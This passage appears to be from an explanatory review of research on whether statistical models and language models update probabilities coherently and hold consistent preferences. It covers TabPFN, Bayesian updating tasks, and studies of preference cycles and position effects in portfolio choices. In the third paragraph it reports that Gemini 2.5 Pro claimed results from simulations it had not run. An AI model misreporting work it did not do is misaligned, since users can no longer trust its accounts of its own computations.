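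Reason and colleagues tested statistical and machine learning models on tables of data and artificial tasks, but not general-purpose language models. Exact Bayesian methods were coherent, as expected. At least one of the two versions of TabPFN, a neural network for predicting from tables, was the most accurate model on each of seven of the eight datasets. But on all five classification datasets, TabPFN was at least ten times as incoherent as a standard approximation to Bayesian updating that was usually less accurate. So the link between coherence and accuracy that Andrews and Sarkar found for answers given at one time need not hold for updates.

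Incoherence over time can matter even when no trader exploits it. A system that chooses which data to collect has to predict how its own credences will change. In one experiment, an approximate model chose data using a standard formula that assumes coherence, and learned less than it would have from data chosen at random. With a formula that used its expected future predictions instead, it did almost as well as an exact Bayesian model. In another experiment, with eight approximate models, two formulas that agree for any coherent model chose different data in 26 to 80 per cent of decisions. The harm from these disagreements depended on the model's accuracy, not its incoherence.

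Filbry and colleagues tested how language models update probabilities. The models identified fictional proteins from a series of measurements, and the prompt stated all the relevant probabilities. Models that had to answer immediately did not follow Bayes' rule. Recent models that could reason before answering came close to the correct probabilities in simple cases. In harder cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of simulations it had not run, but it did well once it could write and run code.

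### Cycles in stated preferences

Researchers have also tested language models for preferences like those of Mr. S. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The researchers then drew groups of three outcomes at random and checked whether the preferences formed a cycle.

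If a model's preferences were random, a quarter of these groups would contain a cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent did. Larger models also expressed firmer preferences, and a single utility function predicted their choices better. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop coherent value systems as they grow.

This is good evidence against widespread cycles, but 500 outcomes form more than 20 million groups of three. A rate just under 1 per cent would leave about 200,000 cycles, and an exploiter needs only one. A money pump also requires an agent to give something up for what it prefers, which the models never had to do.

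The study is weaker evidence that preferences become complete. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so they could not report a preferential gap. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and treated a split between the answers as indifference or low confidence. A preferential gap could produce the same split, and only a test with soured options would tell these explanations apart.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Where a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, the researchers checked whether it also preferred the first to the third. The share of cases in which it did ranged from 85.7 per cent for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 100 per cent for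 four models, including GPT-4o.

How the options were presented had a larger effect. When both portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one position on the list. Adding a third portfolio clearly worse than the other two also changed how strongly models preferred one of those two to the other. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. If the odds were the same for every menu, a score of 0.122 would mean that the third portfolio multiplied or divided them by about 15.

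Buchanan and Foster consider the preference for a position harmless when the portfolios are identical, since the investor gets the same thing either way. However, a trader who controls the order of the options could put a slightly worse portfolio in the favoured position and ask for the better one in exchange. The models reliably chose portfolios with a higher return and lower risk, but the researchers averaged over both orders before scoring this, so their results do not rule out that a model would accept such a swap. The researchers also did not test offers in which a model already owned one of the portfolios.
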